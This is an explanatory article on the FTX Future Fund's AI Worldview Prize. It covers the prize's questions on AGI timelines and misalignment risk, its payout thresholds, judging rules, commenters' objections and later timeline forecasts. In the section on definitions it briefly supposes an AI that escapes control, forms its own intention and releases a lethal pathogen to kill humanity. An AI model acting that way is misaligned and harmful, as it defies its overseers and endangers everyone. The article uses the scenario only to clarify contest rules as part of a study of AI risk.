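# The FTX Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize: questions, payouts, judging and entry rules

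## The fund's three questions and its starting estimates

The FTX Future Fund opened the AI Worldview Prize, an essay contest about the future of artificial intelligence, on 23 September 2022. The fund was part of the FTX Foundation, the charity attached to the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and made grants to improve humanity's long-term prospects. The contest offered between $15,000 and $1.5 million for essays that changed the fund's estimates of when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive and how likely it was to end in catastrophe. FTX went bankrupt that November, before the deadline, and the fund never awarded a prize.

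Five people signed the announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum: Nick Beckstead, who led the fund, Leopold Aschenbrenner, the philosopher William MacAskill, and two colleagues who posted as ketanrama and ab. Beckstead, leopold and colleagues (2022), in *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize*, gave two reasons for the contest. The first was to expose their assumptions about AI to outside criticism. Their spending on AI depended on several hard judgment calls that they thought other people had examined too little. They suspected that AI was a sideshow, or that it deserved even more of their attention, or that they had the broad picture right but were working on the wrong parts of the problem. Any of these would change where hundreds of millions of dollars went. The second reason was to test prizes as a way to give money. They had heard it argued that speculation about AI was foolish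 and that experts could easily show why but hadn't bothered, and a large enough prize might persuade those experts to try.

### Three probabilities, stated as bets

What the fund put up for challenge was a set of credences. A credence is a person's own probability for a claim, here the odds at which they would accept either side of a bet. Someone whose credence is 20% finds $20 a fair price for a ticket that pays $100 if the claim comes true, and would as soon sell the ticket at that price as buy it. The three claims, with the starting estimates, were these:

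- Misalignment risk, 15%: if AGI arrives by 2070, humanity will go extinct or drastically curtail its future potential because it loses control of AGI.
- AGI arrives by 1 January 2043: 20%.
- AGI arrives by 1 January 2100: 60%.

To win one of the large prizes, an essay had to persuade the fund to roughly halve one of these estimates or, for the first two, more than double it.

Betting on extinction is awkward because nobody would be left to collect. Michael St Jules raised this in a comment on the first day and suggested imagining a bettor outside the world whose only stake in it is the payout. Beckstead agreed that this was roughly what he meant. The announcement said that the fund's estimates did not come from detailed models with strong empirical support.

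Beckstead explained in a footnote that, "for the sake of definiteness", the probabilities were his own and did not necessarily represent the views of the team or its funders. Guy Raveh, another commenter, found it odd to offer such a large prize for changing one person's mind when the fund could have rewarded arguments that persuade many people.

The questions also covered less than the worries behind them. Beckstead and his colleagues had named two dangers from advanced AI, loss of control over it and the concentration of power in the hands of whoever controls it, but they included a question about only the first. One of the three possibilities in the announcement was that the fund was right about AI but was working on the wrong part of the problem. Michael Dickens pointed out that an essay showing this would not change any of the three estimates. Beckstead replied that this was an experiment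 and that they had wanted to begin with something they could communicate and judge "relatively cleanly".

### What counted as AGI, and as misalignment

Beckstead and colleagues defined AGI by asking entrants to picture a world where cheap AI can fully replace human labour. In that world, for any job a human can do, some computer program can do it for $25 an hour or less, and there are whole companies with AI managers and AI workers. For the contest, AGI existed once AI systems powered a transformation as profound as the one such a world would go through. The systems did not have to be able to do every job, since people might still prefer a human for emotional support, for instance. PASTA, the writer Holden Karnofsky's term for AI that automates scientific and technological progress, would probably qualify. AI that caused human extinction or drastically limited humanity's future counted automatically,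 even if the transformation did not appear in figures for world output.

On 1 November a commenter called finnhambly asked how that last provision would apply if a person used AI to design a lethal virus they could not have made otherwise, then wiped out humanity with it. Read literally, the definition would make this AGI, but Beckstead ruled that it was not. He would probably count a case in which the AI itself formed the intention, then developed and released the pathogen without human direction, even if it could not yet match the economic output of full automation. An AI could therefore qualify either through economic or similar transformation or by bringing about a catastrophe on its own. The second way means that one event could meet both the first question's condition and its outcome, since an AI of modest economic value that escaped control and killed everyone would count as both AGI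 and a misalignment catastrophe.

Two other rulings concerned the word "misalignment". In October, Eli Lifland, a forecaster, asked about a future that is very good by present standards but locked in at 1% or less of the value humanity could have reached. Beckstead said that this counted. Lifland also asked about an AI that faithfully serves somebody whose values contain a mistake. For example, the person might give no weight to animal suffering, and the omission might become permanent and leave the future with zero or negative value. Beckstead said that this did not count, though he added that it "would be a really big deal". The first ruling is surprisingly broad. It allows for an existential catastrophe that nobody living through it would notice, so entrants had to consider how good the future could be as well as whether AI systems would seize power. Beckstead's one-line answer did not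 explain how a comfortable but mediocre future would come about through *loss of control*, which the question requires.

He also left open when a catastrophe would count as being due to AGI. A commenter called TruePath asked about a nuclear war that was fairly likely even without AI, but in which AGI happened to supply the intelligence that led someone to launch the weapons. TruePath threatened, half-jokingly, to fill an entry with technically valid arguments of this kind unless somebody tightened the wording, and nobody from the fund replied.

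Zach Stein-Perlman asked whether the fund's AGI timelines assumed that no policy, war or safety concern would seriously slow AI down, and Beckstead said they were unconditional. The 20% and 60% estimates therefore account for the possibility that governments or companies hold AGI back, so an entrant could have argued for a lower number on political grounds alone.

### Where the estimates came from

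For misalignment risk, Beckstead relied on one work, Joseph Carlsmith's 2021 report "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?". Carlsmith breaks the case for catastrophe into premises and assigns a probability to each. Beckstead thought these probabilities reasonable and the final figure "perhaps somewhat low". Carlsmith first put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2070 at about 5%, then raised it to more than 10% in May 2022. Both figures allow for the possibility that AGI isn't developed by 2070. Greg Colbourn pointed out in the comments that dividing the later figure by Carlsmith's 65% chance of AGI by 2070 gives a little over 15% conditional on AGI, which matches Beckstead's estimate. The earlier figure becomes about 8% (own calculation).

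Beckstead based his timeline estimates partly on his belief that computers would eventually do whatever brains can do. His starting point was a 2021 report by Tom Davidson, written for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, on what to expect before looking at AI in any detail. The report uses the beta-geometric distribution, which treats each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of producing AGI and represents one's initial belief about that chance as a beta distribution with parameters α and β. After n years without success, the probability of success in the next year is α/(α + β + n), so each failure lowers the estimate a little but never to zero. Davidson's central estimate using this method was an 8% chance of AGI by 2036.

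Beckstead said he was extremely uncertain about how much computing power AGI would need. He spread his belief evenly, on a logarithmic scale, from the amount a human brain uses up to a few orders of magnitude below the amount evolution used to produce brains. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report, also for Open Philanthropy, had reached a similar conclusion after much closer study, though she had since moved to shorter timelines. Under this log-uniform distribution, each tenfold increase in computing power within the range is equally likely to be the one that suffices. If the available computing power grows by a constant factor each year, the chance of reaching the required amount is the same every year, and if growth slows, that chance falls. Beckstead expected progress to continue for some decades and then meet limits, so he put more probability on the earlier decades. Recent deep learning results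 impressed him enough that he would not rule out AGI within five to ten years, but he found no positive argument for such early dates strong enough to move him far from the models' estimates.

The result, in his description, was a roughly trapezoidal probability density from 2022 to 2100, about twice as high at the start as at the end, with a long tail beyond. It is possible to check whether this shape agrees with his two dates. Let x be the fraction of the time from the announcement to 1 January 2100 that has passed. A density that falls in a straight line to half its initial height, scaled so that the total is 60%, gives a cumulative probability of

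0.2 × (4x − x²).

On 1 January 2043, x is about 0.262, and the formula gives 19.6% (own calculation), compared with Beckstead's figure of 20%. A flat density would have given 15.7%, so the extra weight he gave the earlier decades adds about four percentage points.

The same curve also gives probabilities for dates Beckstead did not mention (again own calculations). It reaches 13% by the start of 2036, well above Davidson's 8%, which gives some idea of how much Beckstead added for continuing progress in hardware and algorithms. By the start of 2070 it reaches 41%. Multiplying that by the 15% for misalignment risk gives an overall chance of about 6% that AGI arrives by 2070 and humanity loses its future because of it. These calculations draw more from a rough verbal sketch than Beckstead himself did. He offered a possible mechanism behind the curve, with exponentially growing inputs and logarithmic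 returns, but said he stood by the distribution more than the mechanism.

### The dispute over cruxes

Beckstead invited readers to predict why the contest might fail. The most upvoted answer came from Oliver Habryka, who ran the forum LessWrong: "I feel most stuck because I don't know what your cruxes are." A crux is a belief that, if it changed, would change a person's conclusion. Habryka had begun an essay arguing that the risk was high, but he could not tell whether it addressed anything Beckstead doubted. They had probably read the same arguments, so their disagreement came from some other belief, which Habryka had no way of guessing.

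Beckstead replied that it would help to explain how Carlsmith's probabilities should differ, or to offer a different set of propositions with probabilities and show how they lead to a conclusion. This told entrants what form an argument should take but less about its content, because Beckstead never gave his own probability for each premise. He thought Carlsmith's overall estimate was somewhat low but didn't say which premise should have a higher probability.

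The blogger nostalgebraist asked why an essay would change the fund's views on timelines if expert reviews had not. Open Philanthropy had commissioned outside reviews of the reports Beckstead relied on, and nostalgebraist read all three reviews of Davidson's report on priors as strongly negative. Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser thought the inputs too vague and the choices too arbitrary for a precise figure. Joseph Halpern was uncomfortable with using a single probability measure. Robin Hanson objected that such a simple model is most likely to be wrong at the lowest percentiles of the distribution, which were the ones Davidson wanted from it. Among the economists who reviewed a second Davidson report, on whether AI could bring explosive growth, Ben Jones called growth of 30% a year by 2100 "very unlikely" and Dietrich Vollrath put the chance at about zero. Nostalgebraist added that experts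 who thought the whole subject silly, whom the fund hoped to attract, would disagree with it on so many points that they would not know where to begin.

Davidson answered two days later. He had published a response to each review, and he asked what more nostalgebraist wanted. He thought the complaints from Hájek, Strasser and Halpern were about false precision and gave no reason to think his estimate was too high or too low. Halpern had also called the report the most serious attempt at the question he had seen. Davidson accepted that the economists put much lower odds on explosive growth than he did. He valued the reviews because he no longer feared that he had missed something large, and instead knew of a disagreement whose reasons he understood.

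This is a fair defence of the reports, and Davidson has the stronger argument on precision, because a reviewer who wants a range instead of 8% has not said that the answer is 2%. But his comment did not address Hanson's objection, which matters most to the contest because an estimate for 2036 or 2043 comes from the early, low-probability end of the curve. Davidson was also explaining what had failed to change his own mind, while entrants needed to know what had failed to change Beckstead's.

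Yonatan Cale, another commenter, thought that changing the fund's mind would take some "ping pong", an exchange in which each side finds out where the other disagrees. He worried that without it, essays would attack positions the fund did not hold, nobody would win, and the fund would conclude that $1.5 million had failed to turn up a flaw. Michael St Jules questioned this, asking whether decisive reasons should persuade a reader whatever his cruxes were. Stein-Perlman, who believed he had such reasons, conceded that they should, with "a ton of work". Most of that work would be pointing to arguments that Beckstead already knew and found less convincing than Stein-Perlman did.

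### Timeline forecasts in late 2026

Some of the people in this dispute are still forecasting AGI, and their dates have changed a lot. Lifland now works at the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario "AI 2027". In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (10 November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would likely arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They also gave a 35–65% chance that "Top-Expert-Dominating AI" would arrive before 2028.

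The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an "Automated Coder", an AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human software engineers, had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only slightly shorter timelines. METR, which had access to Anthropic's internal data, then estimated in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company was making progress about twice as fast as it historically had, and guessed that AI accounted for some 80% of the speed-up. Lifland and colleagues translate this into a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. Three months earlier, the chance of an acceleration that large by November had been less than 4% even in their most aggressive model.

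Much of this rests on evidence that outsiders cannot inspect. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of the redacted material could plausibly be read in several ways. The AI Futures Project published hurriedly and warned of possible modelling errors, though it thought they were very unlikely to undermine its main conclusions. Its simpler extrapolations put the arrival of the Superhuman AI Researcher between mid-2027 and mid-2028, and its full model, fitted to METR's figure alone, gives a median of February 2027.

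Both researchers whose work informed Beckstead's timeline estimates responded to METR's findings. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons that doubling overall progress takes far more than doubling research labour, because progress is also limited by computing power, which does not speed up with labour. She estimates a speed-up of perhaps tenfold in labour, close to the twelvefold that Anthropic's staff report informally. She writes that a naive reading of the findings implies much shorter timelines than most outside researchers had projected. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, also makes a "strong update" towards shorter timelines. He is more guarded about what happens after AI has automated AI research, because a shortage of computing power for experiments could still keep progress from accelerating further. He describes himself as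 less bullish than the AI Futures Project.

Croxton (2026) also reported in the defence press, in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, that experts think superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as 2027. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with AI progress over the previous 18 months and found that most had underestimated it, with superforecasters doing so the most.

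None of these milestones matches the contest's definition of AGI. Superhuman AI Researcher covers only one occupation, and is reached when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Top-Expert-Dominating AI is closer, since it beats top human experts at virtually all tasks and can automate all white-collar work. It sets a higher standard of skill than the contest did, but it has no $25 price ceiling and doesn't require AI to have transformed anything yet. The November forecasts also assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down, whereas Beckstead's were unconditional.

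Even so, the gap between the estimates is large. On Beckstead's 2022 curve, the chance of AGI before 2028 was about 5% (own calculation), and his 20% covered another fifteen years, to 2043. Suppose a forecaster takes 35%, the bottom of the AI Futures Project's range, and cuts it by a third to allow for slowdowns and for economies that adopt the technology too slowly to be transformed by 2043. That still leaves 23% (own calculation), before adding any chance that the technology arrives between 2028 and 2043.

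## Prize amounts and the thresholds that triggered them

The contest's two largest prizes, $500,000 and $1.5 million, were for essays that moved one of Beckstead's three estimates to a stated threshold or past it. Smaller sums were on offer for essays that became standard works on a question, or that simply taught the fund the most. Beckstead and colleagues published this schedule:

| Prize | What an essay had to do |
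|---|---|
| $1.5 million | Move misalignment risk from 15% to below 3% or above 75% |
| $1.5 million | Move AGI by 2043 from 20% to below 3% or above 75% |
| $500,000 | Move misalignment risk to 7% or 35% |
| $500,000 | Move AGI by 2043 to 10% or 45% |
| $500,000 | Move AGI by 2100 from 60% to 30% |
| Intermediate sums, at the fund's discretion | Cause an intermediate change |
| $200,000 | Become the new canonical reference on any of the three questions |
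| $200,000 | Become the canonical critique of the fund's position on any of them |
| $50,000 each, three prizes | Be one of the three analyses that most informed the fund's overall view |
| $15,000 each, three to ten prizes | Be among the next most promising entries |

The fund would have paid out at least $195,000 (own calculation) if nobody won a larger prize. It reserved the right to award fewer small prizes if somebody won a larger one. The superforecaster panel could recommend further awards.

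The 2100 question had no upper threshold and no $1.5 million prize, and the announcement did not explain why. Yonatan Cale thought 60% by 2100 was "really low", but an entrant who agreed with him could win one of the large prizes only by arguing about 2043 or misalignment.

For the canonical reference prize, the fund named past works that would have qualified: a 2008 paper by Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, the reports by Cotra and Carlsmith, and Karnofsky's "Most Important Century" series. As examples of critiques, it listed work by Robin Hanson (2011), Karnofsky (2012) and Ben Garfinkel (2021) that "might have" qualified. Most of the reference works are very long, and the fund said it would rather pay for something brief. It said a modest improvement on an existing reference, such as Cotra's update of her own timelines, would not qualify. Beckstead judged that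 the published reviews of Carlsmith's report, though helpful to varying degrees, would not have won large prizes.

Several rules limited what one essay or person could collect. The fund would make at most one award in each of the top categories. If two essays persuaded it to lower its probability of AGI by 2043 below 3%, the more convincing one would win, or they would split the money if they tied. Coauthors would share a prize equally unless they asked for a different split. Someone whose research moved several estimates might receive only the largest prize they qualified for. The fund could also divide credit between entries that together moved its estimate past a threshold.

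The rule about several estimates could easily have mattered. If an essay had convinced Beckstead that AGI was half as likely as he had thought in every year of the century, his estimate for 2100 would have fallen from 60% to 30% and his estimate for 2043 from 20% to 10%. The essay would have reached two thresholds, and the fund would have had discretion to pay $500,000 or $1 million.

### How strong an argument each threshold required

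The change in odds is a better guide to how hard a prize was to win than the change in percentage points, because evidence multiplies the odds. A 15% credence is odds of 15 to 85. If Beckstead saw evidence three times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that was not, his odds would become 45 to 85, or about 35%. The odds factor is the number that multiplies the odds. Its logarithm to base 2 gives the strength of the evidence in bits, so one bit doubles or halves the odds. The last three columns below were calculated for this report, and the next part of this section explains the final one.

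| Change | Prize | Odds factor | Bits | Highest chance the fund could consistently give it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment risk, 15% to 7% | $500,000 | 2.3 | 1.2 | 91% |
| Misalignment risk, 15% to 35% | $500,000 | 3.1 | 1.6 | 43% |
| Misalignment risk, 15% to 3% | $1.5 million | 5.7 | 2.5 | 88% |
| Misalignment risk, 15% to 75% | $1.5 million | 17 | 4.1 | 20% |
| AGI by 2043, 20% to 10% | $500,000 | 2.3 | 1.2 | 89% |
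| AGI by 2043, 20% to 45% | $500,000 | 3.3 | 1.7 | 44% |
| AGI by 2043, 20% to 3% | $1.5 million | 8.1 | 3.0 | 82% |
| AGI by 2043, 20% to 75% | $1.5 million | 12 | 3.6 | 27% |
| AGI by 2100, 60% to 30% | $500,000 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 57% |

A yes-or-no test that is right 70% of the time, whichever answer is true, changes the odds by a factor of 2.3, which is enough to win $500,000 by lowering the first estimate. Raising that estimate to 75% would require a test that is right about 94% of the time (own calculations). Pessimists about misalignment therefore needed a much stronger argument than optimists to win $1.5 million, one that changed the odds by a factor of 17 rather than 5.7.

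The smaller factors measure only what an essay adds to what Beckstead already knew, so they are less modest than they look. He had read most of the well-known arguments, and even a good restatement of an argument has a factor close to 1 for a reader who has already taken it into account.

### What the fund could expect of its own credences

If Beckstead had expected the contest to raise his 15%, he should have raised it before the contest began. The general rule is that the average of the credences a person expects to hold after seeing some evidence, weighted by how likely each one is, must equal the credence they hold now. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, derives it in a line from the definition of conditional probability:

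P(H) = P(H|E) × P(E) + P(H|not E) × P(not E).

Here H is the claim and E the evidence. A likely small rise has to be balanced by an unlikely large fall.

The rule fixes the average change in a person's credence, but they can still predict which direction it will most likely move. Carlsmith, whose report Beckstead relied on, makes this point in *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023). Somebody who is 99% sure who won an election can predict that the newspaper will very probably make them surer. A 1% chance that their credence will drop to zero balances this likely small increase. Carlsmith also uses the rule to show that nobody should think there is more than a 1/x chance that their credence will ever grow x-fold.

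To apply the limit to the contest, suppose Beckstead stops changing his mind once he reaches 35% on misalignment, and let P be the chance that he gets there. His average final credence is then at least 0.35 × P, since his credence in the other outcomes cannot be below zero. That average must equal his starting credence of 0.15, so P is at most 15/35, or 43%. For downward moves, the same argument applies to the probability that there is *no* catastrophe, which would have to rise from 85% to 93%, so the limit is 85/93, or 91%. These limits cover all the evidence Beckstead would ever see, so three months of essays should have had a considerably lower chance of moving him that far.

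The fund strongly suspected that something in its view of AI was wrong. This is consistent with all this as long as it did not know whether its estimates were too high or too low. If it had been certain that its estimate for misalignment would eventually reach either 7% or 35%, it should have assigned a probability of 5/7 to the lower threshold and 2/7 to the upper one. The inner thresholds for AGI by 2043 give the same split (own calculations). When Michael St Jules asked how likely it was that anyone would win, Beckstead said the fund was very unsure.

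Greg Colbourn put misalignment risk at 35% or more, probably above 75%, and thought somebody ought to win the prize for convincing the fund of it. As an outsider, he could consistently expect Beckstead's estimate to rise a long way, but Beckstead could not expect the same and consistently stay at 15%.

Carlsmith had found an error of this kind in his own original estimates. They implied that, on seeing advanced AI systems arrive, he would be about 92% confident that things would be fine. He realised that he expected to be much more frightened than that, so his 5% estimate was already too low.

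### Payment per bit, or only for large shifts

Beckstead and colleagues paid only for large changes to the fund's probabilities because these would have clearer consequences for their grants and be easier to recognise. They also thought that fewer people aimed for changes of this size and that the potential benefit was greater. Nuño Sempere, a forecaster, objected the day after the launch and proposed rewarding essays in proportion to how far they moved the probabilities, for example with a fixed sum per bit.

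He argued, in part, that thresholds make the order of publication matter. Suppose two essays each multiply Beckstead's estimate of the odds of a misalignment catastrophe by 1.75. The first raises his probability from 15% to 24%, and the second raises it to 35% (own calculation). Read literally, the rules give the second author $500,000 and the first nothing, although their arguments are equally strong. The fund could have fixed this by using its power to divide credit. That power would not have helped if two good essays had pointed in opposite directions and cancelled out, because the fund would have been better informed but neither author would have won a large prize.

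Sempere also thought thresholds encouraged one-sided essays, since an author with evidence on both sides gets closer to the prize by publishing only one side. Jay Bailey, another commenter, worried that the money might tempt entrants to argue themselves into a view outside the thresholds. He recommended settling on one's own probabilities before looking at the fund's. Sempere added that most people value their first $50,000 more than their tenth, so a 10% chance of a large prize is worth much less to them than a tenth of the prize for certain.

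At the thresholds, the fund's schedule was already fairly close to payment per bit. Dividing each prize by the bits it required gives between $277,000 and $597,000 per bit (own calculation). Sempere's proposal would have made the most difference to essays that fell short of a threshold. An essay that moved misalignment risk from 15% to 33% would have earned several hundred thousand dollars at those rates, but under the fund's rules it was guaranteed nothing and might have won only a $50,000 prize.

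Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher, replied that an update a tenth of the way to a threshold is worth only about a hundredth as much to a decision-maker as one that reaches it. A small update changes few decisions and improves each only slightly, so its value grows roughly with the square of its size. He gave the example of a funder who thinks short and long AI timelines are equally likely and splits its money evenly between projects suited to each. If the funder moves to 51% for short timelines, it shifts 1% of its budget, and that money does about 1% more good. If it moves to 60%, it shifts 10% of its budget, and that money does about 10% more good.

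Lukas Finnveden pointed out that the example needs logarithmic returns, meaning that each doubling of the money spent on a world adds the same amount of good, and Cotton-Barratt agreed. With that assumption the value of an update has an exact formula. A funder with credence p in S does best to spend a share p of its budget on S. If its credence changes to q and it reallocates, its expected gain is

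q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

Moving from 50% to 51% gives 0.0002 and moving from 50% to 60% gives 0.0201, about 100 times as much (own calculation). For changes in misalignment risk, the formula can be set beside the prizes:

| Misalignment risk, from 15% to | Gain in the two-world model (own calculation) | Prize |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 0.03 | $500,000 |
| 35% | 0.12 | $500,000 |
| 3% | 0.08 | $1.5 million |
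| 75% | 0.90 | $1.5 million |

In this model, the fund underpaid for essays that raised its estimate of the danger. Moving the fund from 15% to 75% was worth eleven times as much as moving it to 3%, but both earned the same prize. Even a move to 35% was worth more than a move to 3%, for a third of the money. This is because a funder at 15% has budgeted little for the possibility that AI is dangerous. If the probability turns out to be even lower, the funder has little money to move, but if it turns out to be 75%, most of the budget is in the wrong place.

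The model is too simple to price real essays. It assumes that there is only one funder, that each dollar helps in only one of two worlds, that returns are logarithmic and identical in both, and that the new credence is trustworthy. A real fund with other causes to support would not spend 15% of its budget on misalignment just because the risk was 15%. Finnveden and Cotton-Barratt both thought the rough square law would still hold for small shifts if returns were not logarithmic, which is the part of the argument that counts against Sempere.

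Finnveden noticed that a small shift in a funder's estimate can look much more valuable to an outside observer than to the funder. If the funder is at 50% and the observer believes the right figure is 60%, he guessed that the observer would value the funder's move from 50% to 51% perhaps ten times as much as the funder does. Under the formula's assumptions, it is 19 times as much (own calculation). Entrants who were sure they knew better than the fund therefore had good reason to want prizes for partial persuasion, even though the fund had little reason to offer them.

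Economists have studied the same question for decades. *Increasing Returns in the Value of Information* (Chade and Schlee, 2000) describes Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz's influential 1984 result that, under seemingly general conditions, the marginal value of a small amount of information is zero. *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information* (Whitmeyer, 2024) explains the intuition. If a decision-maker has a limited number of options, each is best over a range of beliefs, and news that leaves them within that range doesn't change their choice.

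But Whitmeyer shows that the result depends on how one measures information and on the form it comes in. Suppose a fund would change course only if its estimate of misalignment risk fell below 7%. One essay would move that estimate from 15% to either 13% or 17%, with equal chances. Another has a 2% chance of moving it to 3% and otherwise leaves it almost unchanged. By the formula above, the two essays carry about the same amount of information on average (own calculation), but only the second can affect what the fund does. Whitmeyer proves that even a small amount of information has positive value in its most useful form, and that small amounts in the least useful form are almost always worthless. Thresholds steer entrants towards the second kind of essay, which is an argument for the fund's design.

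Another result relevant to Sempere's proposal comes from *Quantifying Information and Uncertainty* (Frankel and Kamenica, 2019). Frankel and Kamenica call a measure of information valid if it matches the value of news in some decision problem, and they show that no ordinary measure of distance between old and new beliefs is valid. Payment per percentage point therefore isn't based on a valid measure, and neither is payment per bit if a bit means a doubling of the odds. Cotton-Barratt's example yields a valid measure because it starts from a decision. Frankel and Kamenica also prove that valid measures are the only payment schemes that never give anyone a reason to delay revealing information.

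That guarantee can hold only on average. Under the two-world formula, the pair of essays that each multiply the odds by 1.75 would earn about 0.06 if paid separately and 0.12 if merged. Two essays that take the fund from 15% to 35% and back would earn 0.22 separately and nothing if merged (own calculations). These effects balance only for someone who does not yet know which way the arguments will point, and an essayist usually does. Cotton-Barratt's practical remedy was to base the total prize on the total change and then divide the credit among the authors.

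Sempere accepted that large shifts might be much more valuable, but he distinguished what the fund valued from what it should reward. Paying people to provide information was harder to distort than paying them to change minds. A smooth schedule in which prizes rose more than proportionally with the size of the shift, with a rule for sharing credit, could have addressed both men's points. The fund had the discretion to pay roughly this way, but an entrant deciding whether to spend a month on an essay could not count on it.

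### Arguments the thresholds left out

Michael Dickens had noted that an essay showing the fund was working on the wrong part of AI would change none of the three numbers. He soon added that the questions also left out tractability, meaning how much a given amount of money or effort can achieve. He thought lowering misalignment risk from 15% to 1.5% would be very hard, but that a tenfold change in the fund's estimate of the cost of solving alignment would be much easier to bring about and would have the same effect on the work's cost-effectiveness. He then said that a tenfold change in cost would matter less than tenfold if the scarce resource were senior grantmakers' time. Beckstead left the questions as they were, but said the fund might do more of this kind if the contest went well.

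A commenter called weeatquince extended the list, noting that no large prize was available for showing that some other risk was more pressing, that wars might matter more than misalignment as such, that long-range forecasts deserve little weight in decisions, or that the fund's philosophical assumptions were mistaken. The commenter feared that the strongest arguments would not be entered, that the fund would not change its mind, and that it would then see no reason to hold a broader contest. Beckstead did not reply. In November philgoetz wrote, more rudely, that the fund had settled on one way of thinking and "just wants help tweaking its Gantt chart".

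David Johnston objected to basing the prizes on changes in probability. Someone might put the chance of catastrophe at 50% because they have no idea, or because they give even odds to a specific theory that any sufficiently capable AI is fatal unless it is very well aligned. The second view implies that halting AI development may be very valuable, while the first implies nothing in particular about what to do. An essay that moved Beckstead from one view to the other could transform his strategy without changing his probability.

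Colbourn, crediting Dickens, also raised a feedback problem. If an essay persuaded the fund that misalignment risk was very high, the fund would spend more on reducing it, and the risk would fall. Colbourn thought it much easier to argue for more than 35% "as things stand", meaning without appreciable further progress on alignment or governance. The fund's question didn't include that condition, so a careful entrant arguing for high risk had to account for the extra spending a winning essay would prompt.

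Others doubted that estimates were what the field needed. The commenter howdoyousay?, who worked in the field, argued that people would want solutions whether the risk was 7% or 35%, and that ideas about governing AI in particular were going unwritten. Emrik (2022), in *Is AI forecasting a waste of effort on the margin?*, worried that such large prizes would draw researchers away from solving the alignment problem and into forecasting it. He also observed that a cheap, working solution would substantially lower the first probability, so the contest was not strictly limited to forecasts. Misha Yagudin answered that the information was very valuable to this funder, which might turn almost entirely to AI if somebody claimed the largest prize. Emrik agreed that such specifics probably outweighed his general arguments in most cases. Yagudin's point is a good one if the fund would have moved its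 money.

Pablo, another commenter, asked why the fund would not also pay for essays that made its existing views more secure. Such essays can also affect decisions, because a funder that expects to change its mind less in future can sensibly spend a larger share of its money now. Beckstead called the suggestion reasonable but said it would have complicated the contest. He also thought his views would become more robust mainly through seeing the best arguments for very different ones, which the contest already invited. That works only if capable opponents enter and fail to persuade him. The largest prize available to someone who simply had a better argument for 15% was the $200,000 for a canonical reference.

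## How the fund and the superforecasters would judge

Beckstead and colleagues warned entrants that they would not read everything, and that they would rely partly on researchers and other people they trusted to decide which entries deserved serious attention. They expected a large prize to come about in roughly this way. An author would publish an essay, and it would get a lot of praise or a trusted person would flag it. The fund would then study it closely, probably talk to the author, and change its estimate.

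Entrants could not appeal, and the fund would not explain why it had rejected an entry or never engaged with it. An entrant who won nothing would therefore not learn whether Beckstead had found a flaw in the essay or had never read it.

The judges would not score quality separately. A commenter, helmetedhornbill, asked how much soundness would matter, worried that a less robust analysis might beat a sounder one that justified a smaller shift in the fund's probabilities. Beckstead answered that plausibility, argumentation and soundness would count through their effect on those probabilities. He and his colleagues listed some things they found persuasive, such as deductively valid arguments with carefully examined premises, explicit probabilities and a fair account of opposing views. A small group of technical experts who reached and explained very different conclusions might also have persuaded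 them.

The fund judged the contest itself because it wanted to improve its own probabilities. Beckstead and his colleagues said they did not expect anybody else to treat their verdicts as authoritative. The fund's aim is a good reason for Beckstead to decide whether he has changed his mind, but it has no bearing on how he should choose what to read. Several commenters objected to how he would make that choice.

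### Which essays would get read

A commenter called Finngoeslong wanted the fund to commit to reading every entry, even if an intern only skimmed each one for ten minutes. The commenter said that half the winners of Open Philanthropy's recent Cause Exploration Prizes had attracted almost no votes or discussion on the forum, and that Open Philanthropy could easily have missed them if it hadn't committed to reading everything. At ten minutes each, skimming a thousand entries would take about 167 hours (own calculation), or roughly a month of one person's time.

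Geoffrey Miller, who expected hundreds or even thousands of entries, defended the use of forum attention. He said many experts spent time on the forums, and their votes and criticisms would help the judges find essays that excited people and had no obvious flaws. Guy Raveh thought this would introduce a large bias, because the experts there already shared the fund's views or were more pessimistic. This is a serious objection for a contest that hoped to hear from people who found the subject foolish. Votes mostly show that readers liked an essay, so they are more open to this bias than critical comments, which can expose a mistake whoever writes them. The next day, Miller noticed that entrants also had a reason to downvote their rivals and withhold useful feedback from them.

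David Thorstad asked for some judges who worried less about AI than was typical in the effective altruism movement. He argued that people find it hard to evaluate views very different from their own, and suggested putting a less worried superforecaster on the judging panel. Giving such a judge a vote on the final verdict would have fitted poorly with the fund's purpose, because the judge could not have decided what Beckstead believed. The judge would have been more useful reading entries and picking out sceptical essays that the fund's usual advisers might pass over.

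### What the superforecaster panel could change

Beckstead and colleagues acknowledged that entrants might doubt whether people who had spent tens of millions of dollars on AI would admit it was a mistake. As a check on themselves, they planned a second panel, on which superforecasters selected by the forecasting company Good Judgment Inc. would reach their verdicts independently.

The term "superforecaster" comes from a forecasting tournament that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, ran in the 2010s. The winning team, led by Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, recruited thousands of volunteers and gave the name to the top 2% each year, according to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*. Good Judgment Inc. also adds the best performers from its public tournament to the group, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*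 (2025). The announcement did not define the term, and a commenter, rgb, worried that outsiders would think FTX had made it up.

The panel would read some of the entries with many votes or nominations. It would look for authors who had won nothing from the fund but would have won if the superforecasters had run the contest. Where the fund had withheld a $500,000 or $1.5 million prize, the panel could secure $200,000 or more for one entrant on each of the three questions. It could also add smaller prizes.

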